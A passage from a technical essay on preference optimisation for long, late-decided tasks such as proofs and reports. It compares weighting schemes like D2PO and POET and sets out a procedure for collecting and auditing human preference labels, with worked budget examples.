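| MBPP (code) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat brought most of the gains in mathematics and code, while training on mathematics brought only about half of the gain on AlpacaEval. An 8B model showed a similar pattern. After training on just 1,000 chat prompts, the 4B model scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, so the training probably drew out abilities the model already had.

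Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognize some correct reasoning. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to begin in a way that leads to better reasoning. The "Okay" experiment showed how much an opening can matter in a base model, so a different opening could explain some of the gain here too. Researchers could measure how much by giving the trained and untrained models the same opening.

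These results suggest that chat training can help with other genres. But the reward model scored complete responses, and Yin and colleagues didn't give later tokens less weight. Their tests also used short programs and problems with a final answer, so they don't show whether the gains extend to written proofs or long reports.

### What early weighting would do to a late-decided task

Suppose two 600-token proofs differ only in their greeting, at $t=0$, and in one token of a decisive step, at $t=550$. Training has raised the log-probability of the right step by 4 and lowered that of the wrong one by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap under ordinary DPO is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Under D2PO with $\gamma = 0.98$, the step's weight is about 0.000015, so the loss stays at 0.69, its value before training.

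Changing the gap between the two greetings by 0.00015 would reduce the D2PO loss just as much. If the greetings are random, the model being trained will learn very little from such pairs. If the better proofs tend to come from a model that opens with "Certainly", the model being trained will mainly learn to open with "Certainly" too.

POET's effect would depend on the proofs' lengths. It would leave these two whole, and the decisive step would keep its full weight. But if the flawed proof had 700 tokens, with its mistake at $t=650$, POET would cut it to 600 tokens, which would remove the mistake but keep the label. Training would then lower the probability of 600 tokens of sound mathematics.

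The D2PO figures follow from its formula, but the effect of either method on proofs, long programs or reports is still a prediction. The two teams measured a gain on chat and small, mixed changes in mathematics. A slower decay would reduce the risk. With $\gamma = 0.9993$, a token at $t=1{,}000$ would keep about half its weight, but training on short chat answers would then be almost the same as ordinary DPO.

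Equal weights don't guarantee that a model will learn from the ending either. Young warns that a reward model's score may become fixed early because of its training data, even when the real outcome depends on later text. If annotators choose between reports after reading only the summaries, their labels could produce such a reward model. Training against it would then mostly improve the summaries.

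## How to collect preferences for tasks decided late

Changing the weights in training can't fix labels that annotators based on openings. A developer who wants better proofs and reports also has to change how people judge them, which takes six steps:

1. Sort the prompts by genre and by where their decisive content usually lies.
2. Run a pilot in which some annotators judge half responses and others judge whole ones.
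3. Move expert hours to the genres where the two sets of labels differ most.
4. Choose what annotators will judge in each genre, such as whole responses or single passages.
5. Check that annotators read the later parts.
6. Audit the labels for signs that openings still determine them.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure.

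### Comparing half responses with whole ones

The developer uses the sorting questions to make a first guess about which prompts are decided late, then tests that guess in the pilot. The developer draws a random sample of pairs from each genre, and three people label each pair independently. Two of them read both responses in full, and the third sees only the first half of each. Nobody should label the same pair twice, because their first impression could influence the second label.

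People who read everything still disagree with one another, so a mismatch between a half label and a whole label may be ordinary disagreement. The developer therefore needs two rates. $W$ is how often the two whole labels agree, and $H$ is how often the half label agrees with a whole label. Together they give a recovered share for human judges:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{H - 0.5}{W - 0.5}$$

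This works without an answer key. Suppose annotators choose the better response with probability $a$ after reading everything and $h$ after reading half, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

$$W - 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)^2 \qquad H - 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2h-1)$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $(h-0.5)/(a-0.5)$, the same ratio as for a scorer. If $W$ is 0.82 and $H$ is 0.66, the recovered share is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Those rates correspond to 90% accuracy on whole responses and 70% on halves.

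Hasty reading or a shared liking for polished openings would distort the labels for whole responses and make a genre look decided early. The pilot therefore needs reading checks at least as much as the main collection does.

About 385 pairs are enough to estimate one agreement rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, since $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 \approx 384$. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 10 points.

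### Dividing the expert hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 2,000 hours of expert time to spend on chat answers, code, proofs and reports. A pair of 6,000-word reports takes 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A chat pair takes 4 minutes, a code pair 18 and a proof pair 24.

In the pilot, each pair gets two whole labels and one half label, which together take two and a half times as long as one whole label. With 100 pairs per genre, the pilot takes 400 hours, and reports account for 208 of them. With 385 pairs per genre, it would take 1,540 hours and leave little for the main collection, so the developer accepts the lower precision of the smaller pilot.

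| Genre | Two whole labels agree | Half and whole labels agree | Gap in points | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74% | 72% | 2 | 0.92 |
| Code | 78% | 70% | 8 | 0.71 |
| Proofs | 82% | 68% | 14 | 0.56 |
| Reports | 74% | 58% | 16 | 0.33 |

The developer gives each genre 200 of the remaining 1,600 hours and divides the other 800 among the genres in proportion to their gaps. Without a pilot, the developer might have divided all 1,600 hours equally.

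| Genre | Equal split | Pairs | Split after the pilot | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 400 hours | 6,000 | 240 hours | 3,600 |
| Code | 400 hours | 1,333 | 360 hours | 1,200 |
| Proofs | 400 hours | 1,000 | 480 hours | 1,200 |
| Reports | 400 hours | 480 | 520 hours | 624 |

Chat loses 40% of its hours but still has by far the most pairs. Dividing hours in proportion to the gaps is a rule of thumb, and the best split also depends on how much the developer wants to improve each genre. Each gap is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, so the 8-point gap for code could be chance. The guaranteed 200 hours limit the damage if the pilot results are wrong.

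### Whole responses

The only direct way to record which finished piece of work someone prefers is to have them compare two whole responses. This is slow when the work is long. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional tasks, each expert comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Agreement was about the same in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more often on reports about law and science than on those about the arts and daily life, so some of the disagreement probably reflects taste rather than careless reading.

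Asking reviewers to judge particular qualities separately recovers some of the information that a single label loses, without requiring much more reading. In *CompareDR* (2026), reviewers compared two research reports on overall quality and on each of five dimensions, choosing the better report or a tie each time. They didn't know which system had written each report and saw no AI judgments.

### Pairs with the same opening

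In a shared-prefix pair, the two responses are identical up to a chosen point and differ after it. Suppose the two 6,000-word reports share their first 4,000 words. The annotator reads the shared part once and then both 2,000-word endings, which is 8,000 words instead of 12,000. This takes 33 minutes instead of 50.

In the invented budget, the developer could spend 320 of the 520 report hours on whole reports and 200 on shared-prefix pairs. This would provide 384 whole-report pairs and 360 shared-prefix pairs, or 744 in all, compared with 624 if every pair were whole. Writing more endings for each opening saves more time. An annotator can read one opening and four endings in 50 minutes and then make six comparisons, but these share endings, so they provide less information than six separate pairs.

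Shared openings also change what DPO learns. If the first $k$ tokens are identical, their terms cancel when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's:

$$s(y_w) - s(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_l)$$

The loss then depends only on what the model writes after the fork, so the model can't lower it just by learning to start with "Certainly". A method that gives later tokens less weight, such as D2PO, would have to count token positions from the fork, or it would remove most of this benefit.

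Developers of AI agents already use the idea. *BranPO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks by generating several continuations of one partial attempt, which puts the training signal in the later part and avoids generating the earlier part again. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) splits an attempt where the agent could use a stored skill, into one branch that uses the skill and one that skips it, and trains only on the first few turns after the split. Both methods rank the branches by their results rather than by human preference, so they don't show how well people can judge two endings of a report.

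The main drawback is that these labels provide no information about openings. A developer who used only these labels could end up with a model that writes good endings to badly planned reports. *Skill or Skip?* combines its split attempts with pairs of complete attempts, and a similar mixture makes sense for reports.

If the shared opening includes a summary that recommends replacing the boiler, an ending whose analysis favors repair will contradict it, and annotators may reject that ending even if its analysis is better. It is safer to leave the summary out of the shared opening and have the model write one for each version after the analysis, though this adds a little reading time.

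### Labels on steps and passages

Annotators can also mark which sentences or steps are good or bad. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2023 on short answers to factual questions. Workers marked irrelevant phrases and false sentences, and noted whether the answer as a whole left anything out. This took about 6 minutes per question, the same as ranking answers by overall preference, and both tasks paid $1.65 per question.

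Marking errors took about four times as long per answer as giving preferences. Workers spent about the same time per question on either task, but those who marked errors covered only one answer, while those who gave preferences compared four.

The detailed labels were easier to learn from, however. A reward model trained to judge which answer left out less information was right 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall preferences was right 57.2% of the time. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much better one reward model is than the other, but it does suggest that a narrow question gives more consistent labels.

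Marking passages can add little time if annotators are already reading two long responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone.

The model that wrote the responses then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from first to last. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, identical up to the edit. Annotators disliked 4.7 passages per response on average, so two responses produced an average of more than nine pairs.

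In human comparisons, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, and the model trained on ordinary preference pairs had 1465. Elo is a scale for paired contests, and this gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 73% for the first model. The gap's 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The larger number of pairs explains little of the gap, because the model still reached 1620 when trained on only 277 of the 1,303 edits.

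Nobody compared the versions before and after each edit, so every label rests on the assumption that the edit helped. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse because their style or aims no longer fit together. They also report that ordinary DPO could fail badly on pairs this similar, and they used a variant designed for such pairs. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall even while both become less probable.

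Passage labels miss faults that have no single location, such as a summary that contradicts a table. Annotators can't highlight a missing cable warning. Exact boundaries are unreliable too. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement on which words to highlight, but Wu and colleagues found reasonably high agreement on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. Annotators should therefore mark whole sentences or steps, and note anything missing in a separate box.

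For proofs, annotators could mark the first step they can't accept and then choose between the proofs. Research on translation supports this order. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked errors and then scored the whole translation. This method was faster and cheaper than having experts classify every error, with the same quality.

### Rubrics

A rubric can direct annotators to content late in a response by including a question about it. But scoring with a rubric takes time, and the scores may not reflect differences that people notice when they compare two responses directly.

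*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested direct comparison and rubric scoring with 51 lawyers on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers picked the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics written by legal experts, that output scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Two outputs got the same score on a given rubric item about three-quarters of the time.

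The lawyers made their comparisons quickly and may have skimmed longer outputs, which is a reason for caution. Each lawyer compared three outputs in three pairs, which would take about 6 minutes at the median speed. Someone reading 240 words a minute could read about 1,400 words in total in that time.

The better outputs also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which output was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better outputs. Some of this association may be legitimate, because careful legal work often needs more words, but readers can also see which document is longer without reading to the end.

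More specific rubrics can help annotators agree about reports. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write a rubric for each pair of research reports. Each rubric included questions about the two reports, examples of good and bad reasoning, and pointers to the passages annotators should inspect. Pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time with no rubric, 79% with a general one and 82% with the specific one.

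The results in *RubricBench* (2026) are compatible with this, though they seem to contradict it, because Zhao and colleagues measured agreement and *RubricBench* measured accuracy. In *RubricBench*, people chose the correct response 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. An AI judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. If everyone using a rubric focuses on the same unimportant passage, they will agree more often and still choose the wrong response.

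Other evidence also favors human-written rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which simple AI-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria, because reviewers who start from an AI draft may stay too close to it.

Even a good rubric works better for some faults than others. In *ReportLogic*, annotators agreed least about whether a report contradicted itself, which is the fault in the invented boiler report. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage.

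Annotators could use a short rubric to guide their reading instead of to assign scores, as Yang and colleagues also suggest. For the boiler reports, an expert might write one question, "Do the ten-year costs support the recommendation?" Annotators would answer it for each report and then choose the report they prefer overall.

### Running the code

On the BigCodeArena platform, people run two programs before choosing between them. The platform shows both results together once both programs have finished, so that people don't favor the faster model. People can also edit the code and try again.

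In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 AI judges predicted these people's choices with and without the results of running the code. The judges could choose either response or a tie. Thirteen did better with the results, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. But InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so a developer should test each judge before relying on it.

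Running code requires a secure environment with the right software installed, and someone has to try the parts that might fail. The AI judges saw only the first screen of interactive programs, so they would have missed a crash on a game's third level, as would a person who played only the first. Running a program also reveals little about how hard it will be to maintain. If that matters, programmers should read the code too, and the developer should record their assessments separately.

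### AI-written criticism

An AI critic can point annotators to a suspicious passage late in a long response before they get tired. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI to find errors in code written by AI. The critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

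In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had a program mark likely errors before annotators saw the translations. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and annotation quality stayed the same.

How the critic presents a problem affects how well people judge it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from sources. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed it too often, and they did worse than people without help on sentences the AI had judged wrongly.

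In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works.

Annotators may also stop looking for faults that the critic didn't mention. *JuICE* (2026) tested AI judges on cultural and language errors in long responses, such as a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had identified. Annotators who checked only the marked passages would have missed most of the errors the models didn't find.

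For tasks decided late, the critic should quote possible problems in both responses and the evidence for them, without recommending either response. Some annotators should work without the critic, so that the developer can compare what each group finds.

### Checking that people read the later part

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response, though they haven't tested this. If every question were about the last paragraph, annotators would soon learn to skip to it. The developer should choose passages at random from the second half and tell annotators to expect questions.

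Answers to a question about the passage give a rough estimate of how many people read it. Suppose 85% of people correctly answer a question with four options. If everyone who read the passage gets it right and the rest guess, the share $c$ who read it satisfies $c + 0.25(1-c) = 0.85$, so $c$ is 0.8. The answer must not appear in the passage's opening. The question should be about a plain fact, or it will also test understanding.

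Recording what annotators read gives more detail but is less comfortable for them. In PreferRead, the mouse-tracking study, de Langis and colleagues paid each annotator $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and they recommend paying more to make up for the slower reading. They discarded only the 1.9% of cases in which the annotator read less than a tenth of the words.

Developers shouldn't reject every label from an annotator who read little of the response. An annotator may have good reason to stop if the first page is in the wrong language. A second label makes more sense when the annotator skipped a passage that could have changed their choice.

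Varying the order in which annotators read sections can keep the same section from always getting the least attention. For example, half the annotators could read a report's chapter on costs before its chapter on safety, and the rest could read the safety chapter first. If the two groups prefer different reports, reading order is affecting the labels.

Showing sections out of order works only when the sections are independent. A proof makes no sense if step 12 comes before the definitions in step 2, and a story loses its surprise if the ending comes first. Many reports define terms in one chapter and use them in the next. For these texts, annotators should read everything in order, then return to a late passage the developer selected and judge it before giving their overall preference.

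To find out whether a late passage influenced the choice, the developer still has to move it to the other response, as with the cable warning.

### Auditing the labels

After collecting the preferences, the developer trains a scorer on some of the new labels and tests how well it predicts the rest from the first half of each response. The scorer must be able to judge partial responses, as Nikulkov's can. The test must use whole-response pairs, because shared-prefix pairs have identical first halves. Nothing in those halves can predict the label, so shared-prefix pairs would pass the test however carelessly people had judged them.

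The recovered share in the pilot is a rough target for the main collection. In the invented example, it was 0.33 for reports. If the scorer gets 70% of the new labels right from half reports and 74% from whole ones, its share is 20/24, or 0.83. A share that far above the target may mean that annotators read less carefully than those in the pilot. It may also mean that the scorer recognized which model wrote each report, so the developer should repeat the test on pairs from a single model.

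Several other results should lead a developer to investigate:

| Failure sign | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Openings still predict labels on late-decided tasks | People stop early, or openings reveal the author | Move a known late fault between the responses |
| The longer response nearly always wins | People use length as a shortcut | Reverse which response is longer |
| Agreement rises, but accuracy on known pairs doesn't | The rubric directs everyone to the wrong passage | Have some annotators work without the rubric |
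| People miss the same faults as the AI critic | They check only what it marks | Plant faults that the critic misses |
| People catch faults at the end but not in the middle | They skip to the last page | Ask about random passages in the second half |
| The trained model's endings improve and its openings get worse | Too many pairs share an opening | Add whole-response pairs |

### What ordinary users value

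Someone could object that this procedure measures the wrong preferences. Most people who ask for a report won't read it as carefully as a paid expert. If they stop after the first page, they may want a model that writes an excellent first page. A model trained on labels from experts who read all 6,000 words could write reports that are thorough but tiresome.

The objection is strongest for writing whose purpose is the reader's experience. If a story bores people by the second page, a brilliant ending doesn't make up for that, and their decision to stop reading is good evidence about its quality. Many chat answers are similar, which is one reason to keep collecting ordinary preferences for them.

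The case for relying on readers' first impressions is weaker when people depend on work they haven't checked. A town council may read only the summary of a boiler report, but it still has to pay the boiler's running costs. Council members skip the table on page 9 because they expect it to support the recommendation. If they learned that it didn't, they would probably change their minds about which report was better, so the expert's label is closer to what they want than their own first impression.

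Some evidence suggests that detailed feedback doesn't have to make responses less appealing. Wu and colleagues asked people to compare the overall quality of answers from two models, one trained on marked errors and the other on overall preferences. People preferred the first model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. But the answers were short and the judges were paid workers, so the result may not apply to people using long reports.

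Ordinary users can say which response they would rather receive, and experts can judge whether the work is sound. A developer can keep both kinds of label and record where each came from. When the two conflict, the developer has to decide which matters more for that task.

An estimate of what users want overall should weight reports by their share of user requests, regardless of how many hours go into comparing them. Suppose chats make up 90% of requests and reports 10%, and a new model wins 50% of chat comparisons and 70% of report comparisons. Its overall win rate is $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 70 = 52\%$, even if half of the labels came from reports.
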